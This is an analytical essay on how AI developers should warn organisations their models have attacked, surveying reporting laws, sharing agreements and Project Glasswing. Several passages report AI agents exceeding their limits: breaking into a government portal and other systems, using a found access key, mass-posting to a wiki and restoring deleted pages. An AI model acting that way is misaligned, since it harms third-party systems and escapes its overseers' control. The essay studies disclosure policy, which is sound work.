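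OpenAI sends notices even when it can't tell whether the information was supposed to be public, so a notice doesn't necessarily mean that an agent broke in. At Victoria's health department, for example, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve settings and survey statistics. OpenAI couldn't say how much of this was off limits, because that depends on the department's own rules. Only a system's owner can settle this, so OpenAI is right to send notices in doubtful cases.

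Each notice a developer sends creates work for the recipient. If 100 recipients each spent a 40-hour week checking their systems, they would spend 4,000 hours in total, about two years' work for one person. Developers should therefore state in each notice whether they have confirmed a break-in, suspect one or can't tell if the material was public, so that a small organisation knows whether to call in investigators that night.

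### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September, six days after its email to Services Australia, OpenAI published a voluntary process for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour by its models that goes against what people intended. It released six reports the same day. The cases included models uploading files to public websites and one model using an access key it had found exposed online.

Under OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, the company tracks, investigates and discloses such cases. Any employee can flag one, and the safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks, which Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, set out:

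| Track | Deadline for a public report |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer |

OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, but security, legal and disclosure obligations can delay the details.

These deadlines would have done little for Services Australia. Twelve business days from 11 August would have ended on 27 August, two weeks before the email, but a complex case with an outside victim generally goes on the slowest track, and the deadlines apply only to public reports. A developer has good reasons to delay publication while somebody else's flaw is unfixed, but they don't justify delaying a private call to the victim. The two therefore need separate deadlines, with the private one first. Australian officials spent part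 of September worrying that OpenAI would announce the break-in before the government was ready.

OpenAI also selects cases for their value as evidence. It gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety, according to Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*. These criteria are sensible for research, but another break-in by a familiar method could badly disrupt the organisation attacked even if it taught researchers little.

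### Who decides, who knows and who pays

Critics first object that the company decides what counts as an incident. In May and June, OpenAI's agents wrote about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers to exchange answers. A moderator began deleting the pages, and the agents put up backups. SiliconANGLE reports that visitors from OpenAI's office network appeared on 21 June and the editing stopped the next day, which suggests that somebody at the company knew by then. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the episode only on 5 September, after outside researchers had made it public. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks.

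OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question and handled only the Hugging Face case as a security incident. This classification determined who heard about each case and when. OpenAI's governance framework leaves similar room for judgement, since the company analyses whether the law requires a report and whether any other outreach is "advisable". The passage on external reporting names authorities as the recipients and does not commit OpenAI to telling victims.

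Other developers have the same freedom. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) recounts that Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The case also raises the question of whether the laboratory or the developer should warn the victims. An agreement should oblige both to do so, because a duplicate warning does less harm than no warning.

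Stone's second objection is that the developer holds almost all the evidence, which gives it power over the victim's response and any later argument about liability. Hugging Face had its own detailed log, but Services Australia didn't know anything had happened until OpenAI told it. The third objection is that the victim bears the cost. Stone asked what the portal break-in had cost the Australian government in staff time and outside help, and nobody could say.

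Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that no industry-wide framework existed and that the company hoped its own would inform shared standards. OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. Employees who want to disclose a case but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders. Kwon promised immediate notices and regular updates, and said OpenAI would support a legal duty to report breaches. OpenAI also published a technical report on Hugging Face and allowed an outside investigation, but the European Union's AI Office found its disclosure insufficient and opened an inquiry.

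These improvements partly meet the first two objections. However, the company still handles the appeal itself, and none of the promises covers the victim's costs.

### What an agreement should require

Every developer should have a contact who answers at any hour and has the authority to start a search of its records. When a victim asks whether a model was involved, the developer should reply within hours, even if only to say that it is still searching. It must search its internal training and test runs as well as its customers' accounts. If OpenAI had searched only customers' accounts in July, it would have wrongly cleared itself, because the intruders were its own agents. Organisations that sign the agreement should also list the telephone number of whoever handles their break-ins. If a developer can't find a victim's number, it should ask the national response team to make the call.

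The deadline for the first notice should start when the developer suspects a break-in. It can't start with every alert, because AI systems searching 50 petabytes of records will raise many false alarms. Two limits would be better, such as three days for a person to examine a serious alert and 24 hours to notify the organisation if that person thinks a break-in is likely. Without the first limit, a developer could delay the notice by leaving alerts unread. In the Australian case, the 24-hour limit alone would have brought the notice forward by four weeks.

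The same deadline can apply when outsiders misuse a model, though the agreement could allow a short delay if the police request it in writing. Police may want to watch the attackers for a while, and a warning to one target could alert the attackers. The developer could not delay just because it wants a complete picture first. Anthropic sent notices while it was still mapping the 2025 campaign.

As soon as it suspects an attack, the developer should also stop deleting relevant records, including the instructions it gave the agent, the agent's commands, the network traffic and the model's answers. The largest companies evidently have enough storage for this, since OpenAI is reviewing test runs from as far back as November 2025. If the developer also records a digital fingerprint of the files and gives it to the victim, both can later check that nobody has changed them.

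When a developer's own agents have broken into an organisation's systems, the victim's investigators should be able to read the preserved logs of everything the agents did there and question the staff who ran the test. The developer can protect its trade secrets with a confidentiality agreement. Customers' transcripts need more care, because they may contain an innocent account holder's data or files stolen from other victims. The developer should hand over the parts of those transcripts that concern the victim, with addresses and times that the victim can compare with its own logs. Letting in an outside investigator, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident, can add credibility, but that investigator might not ask the questions that matter most to the victim.

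When a developer's own agents break into an organisation, the developer should pay the victim's reasonable costs even if it was not careless, because it chose to run the test and the victim had no say. Minor cases would cost little. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 4,000 hours of checking in the example above would cost $400,000, less than OpenAI spends each day on its log review. A serious intrusion would cost far more. When outsiders misuse a model, the attackers are to blame, so the developer should provide evidence and staff time for free, but owe compensation only if it ignored clear warnings or missed the deadline for a notice.

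Developers who have to pay victims may look less hard for them. The agreement can reduce this risk by raising the payment for each day a notice is late, and raising it again if the victim or a journalist discovers the break-in first. A fixed sum for the first few days' work, paid without proof of expenses, would help people like the wiki's moderator, who are unlikely to have recorded their hours.

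## What does the law require the parties to report, and what does it let them share?

Parties to an agreement can set their own deadlines for telling one another about an attack, but they can't contract out of statutory deadlines. Until 2026 few statutes covered flaws in products. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) observe in *Get Ready*, a law firm's guide, that companies' disclosure practices had mainly followed voluntary efforts to share intelligence. The reporting duties in the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act then took effect on 11 September 2026. The United States still relies mostly on voluntary sharing, and the US law that protects companies when they share information is due to expire on 11 December.

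### Who must report what

Several laws can apply to one attack because each covers a different party.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU), since 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | A flaw that a malicious actor has exploited, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
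| NIS2 directive (EU), through national laws | Operators of important services, such as hospitals and power companies | A significant incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report a month later | National response team or regulator |
| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | Whoever controls the personal data | A breach likely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Data protection authority |
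| AI Act (EU) | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The EU's AI Office |
| Critical-infrastructure reporting rule (US), not yet in force | Operators of critical infrastructure | A qualifying incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a payment | CISA |
| California's frontier AI law, since 1 January 2026 | Developers of the most capable models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case |
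| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of such models | A safety incident | 72 hours | A new state office for AI oversight |

These reporting periods begin only after someone exploits a flaw or suffers harm, so using an AI model to find a flaw does not start them. China's 2021 rule has no such condition.

### The European platform

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that becomes aware that someone has exploited a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or other protection becomes available or, for a severe incident, one month after the 72-hour notification.

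The manufacturer files each report once, through a website that ENISA runs. The report goes to ENISA and to the response team of the country where the manufacturer makes most of its decisions about product security. That team passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale. A manufacturer that picks the wrong country may have to file again, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). The site has no interface for automated reports, so a manufacturer with five exploited flaws has to complete five forms by hand.

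ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists only a few compulsory fields for the early warning at 24 hours: the manufacturer, the product, a title, the type of report and, if known, the countries where the product is available. At 72 hours, the manufacturer must also report the nature of the flaw and of the exploit, and any measures users can take. A full description is not required until the final report. A company that wants to keep the technical details of an unfixed flaw secret can therefore legally leave them out of its early warning.

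It is harder to determine when a company becomes aware than how long it then has to report. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a customer's complaint, a press report or the company's own investigation can start the reporting period, and the duty continues after the company stops supporting a product. The firm advises companies to decide what counts as becoming aware and who makes that judgement. The Australian agency that took nearly 36 hours to read OpenAI's email would have missed a 24-hour deadline if the period had started when the email arrived.

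The Act defines an exploited flaw as one for which there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has used it without the system owner's permission. It is unclear whether this covers an AI developer's own agents. Nobody at OpenAI wanted its models to break into Artifactory in July, and a vendor whose product was broken into that way today could argue that no malicious actor was involved. The vendor might still have to report the break-in as a severe incident, since that category doesn't depend on anyone's motives. An agreement can remove the doubt by having vendors report break-ins by a developer's agents as exploitation.

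Ferry's three volunteers probably do not have to report anything, because the duty applies to those who sell products. From 11 December 2027 it will also apply to open-source stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that support free software intended for commercial use. The archive company sells Ferry inside its own product, so it is already a manufacturer.

### What AI developers must report

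The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office. A serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act doesn't set a deadline in days, but developers that signed the accompanying code of practice promise a first report within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These periods begin when a developer learns that its model was involved, so a developer that doesn't look for its model's part in an attack may never face a deadline.

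California's threshold is much higher. Its critical safety incidents include the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model, if either causes death or injury. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer, outside a test, also counts if the deception materially increases such a risk. An ordinary break-in at a hospital would not qualify, and the entry into Australia's Medicare portal probably wouldn't have either.

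These AI laws also don't require the developer to tell the organisation that its model attacked, only to report to public authorities. OpenAI's voluntary publication deadlines don't fill that gap.

### The American rule still waiting for approval

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, but the duty to report starts only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025 to finish it. The final version went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

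Many who commented on the proposal wanted a rule that was narrower and more consistent with other federal duties. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has said that aligning it with existing requirements received "a lot of attention" (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)). Until the rule's text is public, companies can't check that claim or be sure whether the rule covers them.

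CISA introduced a more detailed reporting form on 9 November. It asks whether an incident involved malware, deception of staff, hacking techniques or an insider, and describes the attacker's actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack methods. Neither CISA's announcement nor Mascellino's account of the form mentions a question about AI. If CISA doesn't ask whether an AI system carried out the attack, it will have trouble counting AI-enabled attacks.

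### A flaw exploited on a Friday

Suppose the archive company is based in Germany and sells its medical archive in Europe and the United States. A researcher has used an AI model to find the Ferry flaw, and the parties have agreed to keep it secret until 18 December 2026. On Friday 4 December, hospitals in France and Ohio find intruders who came in through the archive. The French hospital calls the company at six that evening. On Sunday at noon, an AI developer discovers that the attackers had used its model to find the same flaw. The company and the volunteers release their fixes on Thursday 10 December at six.

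| Party | Duty | Time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| French hospital, aware Friday 16:00 | NIS2 early warning | Saturday 16:00 |
| French hospital | NIS2 notification | Monday 16:00 |
| French hospital | Data protection notice, if patients' data is at risk | Monday 16:00 |
| French hospital | NIS2 final report | 7 January, if it sent the notification on Monday |
| Archive company, aware Friday 18:00 | Cyber Resilience Act early warning | Saturday 18:00 |
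| Archive company | Cyber Resilience Act notification | Monday 18:00 |
| Archive company | Cyber Resilience Act final report | 24 December |
| AI developer, aware Sunday 12:00 | First report under the AI code, if this is a serious incident | Friday 11 December for a cybersecurity breach; Tuesday 8 December if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure |
| Ohio hospital, aware Friday | Federal health privacy notice, if 500 or more patients are affected | 2 February |

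The table counts weekend hours, which is the safe way to plan. Five of the nine deadlines, all of them in Europe, pass by Monday evening. If the American infrastructure rule were in force and covered the Ohio hospital, it would add a sixth. The researcher and Ferry's volunteers have no deadline, although they know the most about the flaw.

The archive company promised secrecy until 18 December, but the law requires it to warn two authorities by Saturday evening despite that private promise. The embargo should end soon anyway, because attackers are using the flaw. But the fix won't be ready for another six days, and the company has to decide how much to reveal before then.

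The company's duty to its customers threatens secrecy more than its duty to the authorities does. Under Article 14 of the European Union's Act, a manufacturer that learns of an exploited flaw must inform affected users, and where appropriate all users, and where necessary tell them how to protect themselves. The Act sets no deadline in hours for this notice, but if the manufacturer is too slow, the national team may inform users instead. Once several hundred hospitals have been told to switch off Ferry's login page, an attacker can easily learn where to look. The company should therefore agree the wording with Ferry's volunteers on Friday night, because the same message will expose their 4,000 other users.

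### Holding a report back

The Act does allow the German team to delay passing the company's report to other countries. The decision belongs to the team, and the company can only ask. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026), the team must first judge that circulation would do more harm than good and that handling labels such as the Traffic Light Protocol can't reduce the danger enough. One of four further conditions must also apply:

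- The manufacturer expects to provide a fix or other effective protection within 72 hours. If it misses that time, the team must circulate the report.
- The report contains enough to build an exploit. The delay then lasts until users can protect themselves.
- The team can give its counterparts enough information to act on without sending the whole report.
- The team is already acting as a trusted intermediary in a coordinated disclosure. It may then wait until the parties consent, but no longer than strictly necessary.

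The archive company can't use the 72-hour condition on Saturday, because its fix is five days away, but it can by Monday evening. The condition about exploits helps less than it seems to. Advice to users counts as protection, so that ground for delay ends as soon as the company can tell hospitals to switch off the login page. The best choice for the weekend is a partial warning that gives the product's name and the advice, because other national teams can use it to protect their hospitals without knowing how the flaw works.

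The Commission expected that few reports would contain enough information to build an exploit. That was reasonable when attackers had to do the remaining work themselves, but Madhavapeddy's experiment with the OCaml library suggests that such reports may become common, at least for simple flaws. If national teams read the condition literally, they could delay many reports that the law meant to circulate at once.

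A team may also withhold a report from a particular counterpart if that counterpart has been hacked or can't keep information safe. ENISA normally sees everything immediately, but it receives only an outline of the 72-hour notification if the manufacturer marks one of three exceptional conditions, for example that the attack has stayed within one country or that circulating the report would create an imminent high risk. ENISA can then recommend full circulation if it sees a danger to the whole European market.

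### The fear of a central store

While the Act was still a draft, fifty security specialists warned in an open letter that these reports would give dozens of government agencies a real-time database of unfixed flaws, which governments could misuse for surveillance (Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Could be Exploited for Surveillance, Experts Warn*). The EFF, an American digital rights group, added that the database would attract hackers and that intelligence agencies could add the flaws to their arsenals. It also pointed out that manufacturers would have little influence over how well government agencies protected the database.

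Legislators responded by sending reports to national teams first instead of to ENISA alone, which The Record noted had just over 100 employees. They also added the power to delay circulation. Reports are still stored centrally, because ENISA runs the platform and normally receives each one at the same time as the national team. Articles 14 to 17 require strict security for information about unfixed flaws but do not ban sharing it with intelligence services.

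The leak formula used earlier for early notice can also estimate the risk here. If a product is on sale in all 27 member states, 27 national teams and ENISA may receive the report. If we assume each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 24.5 per cent. If only the first team and ENISA have it, the chance falls to 2 per cent. The delay is therefore worth requesting whenever a partial warning would serve the same purpose.

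The critics' case is weaker for flaws that attackers are already using, since at least one hostile group knows about them and other countries need the warning. It will become stronger when ENISA opens the platform to voluntary reports, which may cover any vulnerability, including those not yet exploited. A finder with an unexploited flaw should keep the details off the platform until a fix exists, unless they need a national team to coordinate.

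### The American permission to share

The United States requires less reporting but has a broader law on voluntary sharing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about threats with one another and with the federal government. Its definition of a threat indicator includes security vulnerabilities and methods of exploiting them. Companies that follow its rules are protected from liability for sharing and from antitrust claims, and the public can't obtain the shared material through disclosure laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. Companies must remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat.

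The Act doesn't mention AI, but its existing definitions cover exploits whether a person or a model wrote them, so they cover much of what an AI developer would want to share after an attack. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, thinks there is a good case for that reading. He still wants Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)). It is less clear whether the definitions cover a list of the text prompts that attackers used against a hospital, and a cautious lawyer might advise against sharing it.

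Companies also can't be sure that the Act will stay in force. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. It lapsed until 12 November, and again for several days after 30 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains that on 3 February President Trump signed an extension to the end of September, which also applied retroactively to the gaps. A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Retroactive protection helps companies that shared information during the gaps, but it came too late to persuade others to share at the time.

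In the Friday example, the Act would expire one week after the attack. The AI developer would have full protection for evidence it sent the archive company on the Thursday before the Act expired, but might have no protection for sharing what it found that Saturday.

Few members of Congress oppose the Act, but Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked any long renewal that doesn't also limit government pressure over online speech. The House's defence bill for 2027 would extend the Act for ten years, but the Senate's would not. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the House's extension, arguing that AI had shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation (Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

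It is unclear how much harm the uncertainty has done. The Congressional Research Service warned that exchanges between companies, and even the market for security services, "may collapse" without the Act. Daniel has seen no such collapse. He reported little change among organisations that already shared information, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new ones from starting. His members have contracts and experienced lawyers, so they are the companies least likely to stop sharing. The uncertainty is more likely to deter a hospital or an AI developer from joining its first agreement.

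### Competitors, lawyers and user conversations

Even without the 2015 Act, sharing technical details of an attack is unlikely to break American antitrust law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a joint policy statement in April 2014 that properly designed exchanges of this kind should not raise concerns, because the information is usually technical and not about prices, output or business plans. The statement is guidance, so it doesn't give the certainty of an exemption, and a private company could still sue. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could safely tell one another which accounts and methods attackers used, but they should not use the same meeting to agree how much each will charge for a security model or which customers will get it.

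Companies that share information can lose legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers out of court. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* lists the protection of privilege among the things that disappear when the Act lapses. The Act's wording covers information given to the federal government, so it is a weak basis for sending a lawyer's report to another company. Privilege may also be weaker than companies assume. After the bank Capital One lost customers' data in 2019, a federal court ordered it to hand over an outside firm's report on the breach, largely because the bank would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit. The parties can reduce the problem by keeping two documents: a technical one to share, with times, addresses and commands, and a legal assessment that stays with the lawyers.

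Unlike most firewall logs, an AI developer's logs can contain people's conversations, which makes them harder to share. European data protection law allows personal data to be processed for security, but only as far as is strictly necessary and proportionate. Giving a victim only the passages that concern it fits that test much better than giving it an account's whole history. In the United States, the 2015 Act permits the sharing of threat indicators despite other laws, including those that limit when communications providers may reveal what their users wrote. It is unclear how far those limits apply to chatbots, so if the Act lapsed, an AI developer could not quickly establish during an emergency what it was allowed to share.

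Reports to governments have some protection of their own. CISA can protect voluntary incident reports under its Protected Critical Infrastructure Information Program. In Europe, reporting a flaw doesn't in itself increase a company's liability, though the company may still be liable for having sold a defective product.

### Researchers who report in good faith

The Cyber Resilience Act also provides that people who report voluntarily take on no new obligations by doing so. But it doesn't affect criminal investigations and prosecutions, so a researcher who broke the law to find a flaw can still be prosecuted after reporting it. Some countries give researchers more protection. Since 2023, Belgium has protected those who meet set conditions, including promptly notifying the affected organisation and the national cybersecurity centre.

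In 2022, the US Justice Department adopted a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research under the federal computer-crime statute. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or private companies, and a later administration could withdraw it. Advance authorisation from a system's owner protects researchers better, but Ferry's volunteers can't authorise anyone to test the hospital's server.

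This limit matters more when AI agents do the research. A person who finds a flaw in a copy of Ferry at home can stop there, but an agent with internet access may go on to try the exploit on somebody's live server, as OpenAI's agents did in Australia. The researcher would then need permission from the server's owner, who doesn't know about the test. Good intentions would be a weak defence if the researcher had left the agent unsupervised.

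### What needs a signature and what needs a statute

A memorandum can settle most conflicts between reporting and secrecy. It should state that no promise of secrecy prevents a report required by law, and that whoever files one tells the coordinator before filing if possible, and otherwise at the same time. Each manufacturer can choose its national team and register a representative now. ENISA advises companies to register only when they have something to report, to spare the national teams work, but a company that waits will have to set up accounts while it is dealing with an exploited flaw. The parties can also agree to leave technical details out of the 24-hour warning, request delayed circulation whenever a partial warning would protect users, and answer within hours when a national team asks for their consent to release the rest.

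When the parties share information with each other, they can limit it to technical facts, remove personal data first and avoid discussing prices. These rules would satisfy the 2015 Act while it is in force and reduce the risk if it lapses. The agreement should also state the basis on which members will keep sharing after a lapse. Otherwise each member's lawyers will decide separately, and the most cautious members will probably stop sending evidence when others need it.

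Private parties can't grant one another immunity from outsiders' lawsuits, protect a researcher from prosecution or stop a government from using a reported flaw for espionage. They also can't bind an AI developer that refuses to sign an agreement. Congress could deal with much of this by renewing the 2015 Act for several years and adding AI to its definitions. The European Union could forbid the use of reports on its platform for intelligence purposes, which would answer the critics better than another power to delay.

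The most useful new law would make the 24-hour warning to victims compulsory for every AI developer. A report to the government would not be enough, because a hospital that never sees the report won't know to change its passwords.

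## Which agreements already exist, and have their signers kept to them?

Until a law requires that victims be warned, whether a hospital gets a warning depends on what companies and governments have promised one another. They have promised a lot, much of it since AI models became good at finding security flaws. Few of these promises cover an attack already under way, and even fewer set a deadline.

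### The agreements side by side

The oldest arrangements come from ordinary cybersecurity. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and the Department of Homeland Security signed a memorandum on security flaws in those devices. The department coordinates disclosure, and the FDA judges what a flaw could do to patients. If regulators treated the archive that contains Ferry as a medical device, the department could ask the FDA whether hospitals can safely switch off the archive's login page for a week, which Ferry's volunteers couldn't answer.

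American electricity companies have long lent one another repair crews after storms, and their cyber mutual assistance programme extends this to computer emergencies. All participating companies sign a confidentiality agreement in advance. A company in trouble can then ask for specialists, and the others decide whether to send any. By contrast, the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies led by Michael Daniel, requires its members to contribute a minimum amount of intelligence in order to receive what the others contribute.

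Agreements about AI came later. In 2024, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, by Joe O'Brien and colleagues, proposed handling dangerous AI capabilities much like software flaws. A developer that found its model could write working exploits, for example, would report this to a clearinghouse, which would alert the government agencies able to prepare defences. In January 2025 CISA published a playbook for sharing information about AI-related incidents and flaws. Two months later the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities.

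The table adds the arrangements of 2026, which the rest of this section discusses.

| Agreement | Parties | Trigger | Deadlines | Duties | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device memorandum, 2018 | FDA and Department of Homeland Security | A flaw in a medical device | None for fixes | Coordinate disclosure; assess harm to patients | None |
| Cyber mutual assistance | Electricity companies | A member's request for help | None | Keep information confidential; helping is optional | Those in the confidentiality agreement |
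| Cyber Threat Alliance | Security companies | None; members share continuously | Regular minimum contribution | Share intelligence | Loss of access |
| CISA's AI playbook, January 2025 | CISA and willing companies | An AI-related incident or flaw | None binding | None; sharing is voluntary | None |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, 2025 | Member AI developers | A flaw, threat or worrying capability | None public | Share it with other members | None public |
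| Project Glasswing, April 2026 | Anthropic and organisations it selects | None; partners search continuously | None public | Use the model for defence | None public; Anthropic controls access |
| Gold Eagle, July 2026 | US agencies and willing companies | A flaw found with AI | None for companies | None; participation is voluntary | None |
| Open letter, August 2026 | More than 100 companies and organisations | None | None stated | Strengthen defences; support weaker organisations | None |
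| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six AI companies | None; continuing controls | First due 31 December 2026 | Controls, audits and board oversight | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | A serious incident, for alerts | None | Share alerts; outside testing "where appropriate" | None |

None of these agreements clearly obliges an AI developer to notify an organisation whose systems a model has broken into. Only the Cyber Threat Alliance punishes members for failing to share information. The medical device memorandum has the clearest division of work, but both of its parties belong to one government and already had legal duties in the field. Competing companies start with much less in common.

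### Why voluntary sharing fades

CISA runs a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing that lets organisations exchange machine-readable indicators of compromise. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that participation had fallen, partly because an important federal contributor had stopped sending indicators over security concerns. Fewer indicators don't necessarily mean less protection, since lists of addresses go stale quickly. But the episode does show that a voluntary system can depend heavily on one participant, which is free to leave.

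The government's side of an agreement can weaken too. CISA's AI playbook tells companies what to send the agency, but the administration has since cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, an American policy institute. An anonymous industry source complained in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) that companies now found it harder to know whom to share intelligence with. This is only one source, but the complaint is easy to believe, because the playbook is of little use to companies whose contacts at CISA have left.

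Even when the agency receiving reports works well, members have reasons to stop sharing. Suppose ten companies agree to report attacks to one another. Each report costs its sender $10,000 in analysts' and lawyers' time, and saves every member, including the sender, $3,000. A report therefore saves the group $30,000, but its sender loses a net $7,000.

| What one company does | What the other nine do | Its result when each has one attack to report |
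|---|---|---|
| Reports | Report | Gains $20,000 |
| Keeps quiet | Report | Gains $27,000 |
| Reports | Keep quiet | Loses $7,000 |
| Keeps quiet | Keep quiet | Nothing |

The company is $7,000 better off keeping quiet, whatever the others do. If all ten reason this way, each gains nothing, although each could have gained $20,000.

Expelling members who keep quiet can solve this if the agreement is used often. Suppose the ten companies exchange reports every month and expulsion lasts a year. An expelled company loses 12 × $20,000, or $240,000, so even a 3 per cent chance of being caught outweighs the $7,000 it would save by keeping quiet. If they exchange reports only once a year, expulsion costs $20,000, and the chance of being caught would have to exceed 35 per cent to outweigh the saving.

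Serious AI-enabled attacks are closer to the yearly case, and silence is hard to detect because nobody outside a company knows what it hasn't reported. Services Australia did not know for 83 days that OpenAI had anything to tell it. A developer whose own agents have broken into an organisation also has more to lose by reporting than in the example. It risks lawsuits, an official inquiry and bad publicity, while most of the benefit goes to the victim.

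The Frontier Model Forum's agreement may have the same problem, but outsiders can't tell because the members exchange information privately. The agreement also covers only the members, so a hospital that suspects an AI model was involved in a break-in has no right under it to ask them for information.

### Project Glasswing: when sharing pays

Project Glasswing avoids part of this problem by giving companies something they want. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws, to search their own products and open-source software. The twelve launch partners included Anthropic itself, Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered free use of the model worth as much as $100 million, and said it would give another $4 million to groups that work on the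 security of open-source software. IBM announced in May that it had joined, and on 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations.

The best evidence on the results comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a study of 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. It compares the twelve launch partners and IBM with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from the model throughout. It uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much each group changed rather than their totals. Suppose a Glasswing firm went from 30 published flaws a month to 80, while Chinese firms' numbers rose by a fifth. The Glasswing firm's expected figure without the model would be 36, so the other 44 would be attributed to access.

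This comparison works only if the two groups would have changed in proportion without access. Mosk found no sign of diverging trends in the months before access, and no effect when testing a pretend launch date a year earlier. Chinese firms also did not start publishing less after April; a drop could have made the Glasswing firms look better by comparison.

| What Mosk measured | Change at firms with access |
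|---|---|
| Published flaws | More than doubled, about 36 more per firm each month |
| High-impact flaws | About two and a half times as many |
| Flaws that strangers can exploit remotely without a password | About twice as many |
| Time to fix reported flaws | No slower |
| Share exploited within a month of publication | Down 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% |
| Chance that attackers were already using a flaw when it was published | Down about 70% |

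These are changes relative to Chinese firms. Compared with 26 large firms outside China that were not members at the launch, the chance that attackers were already using a published flaw fell by about 60 per cent. That comparison ends in May because some of the 26 may have gained access in June.

The share of published flaws that attackers exploited fell because the number of published flaws grew, while the number exploited did not change. If a firm used to publish 1,000 flaws and attackers exploited 14, the share was 1.4 per cent. If the firm now publishes 2,800 and attackers still exploit 14, the share is 0.5 per cent, although just as many flaws are in use against its customers. There was a real worry that publishing many more flaws would give attackers more to work with. The study shows that it didn't, but not that customers suffered fewer attacks.

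Mosk acknowledges other limits. Anthropic picked the partners, all of them large American organisations with staff to handle the findings. Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules. They couldn't use other American models either, so some of the difference may come from access to those models and not from Mythos. The data also don't show when users installed the fixes.

The study's finding on repair times needs particular care because one of its measures, the time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the flaw, covers only published flaws. A flaw that a partner found in May and still hadn't published in October isn't in the data. There may be many such flaws. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month, most of which they had not yet disclosed.

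Researchers outside the programme also shifted towards other companies' code. Those who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many elsewhere. They often earn a bounty for each flaw, and they now had to compete with a model they couldn't use. For a project like Ferry, this probably means more reports from skilled people, which is good for its users but adds to the volunteers' work.

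Glasswing shows that companies will voluntarily do a lot of defensive work when they get a powerful tool, free credits and safer products in return. It is weaker evidence that they would share bad news about themselves.

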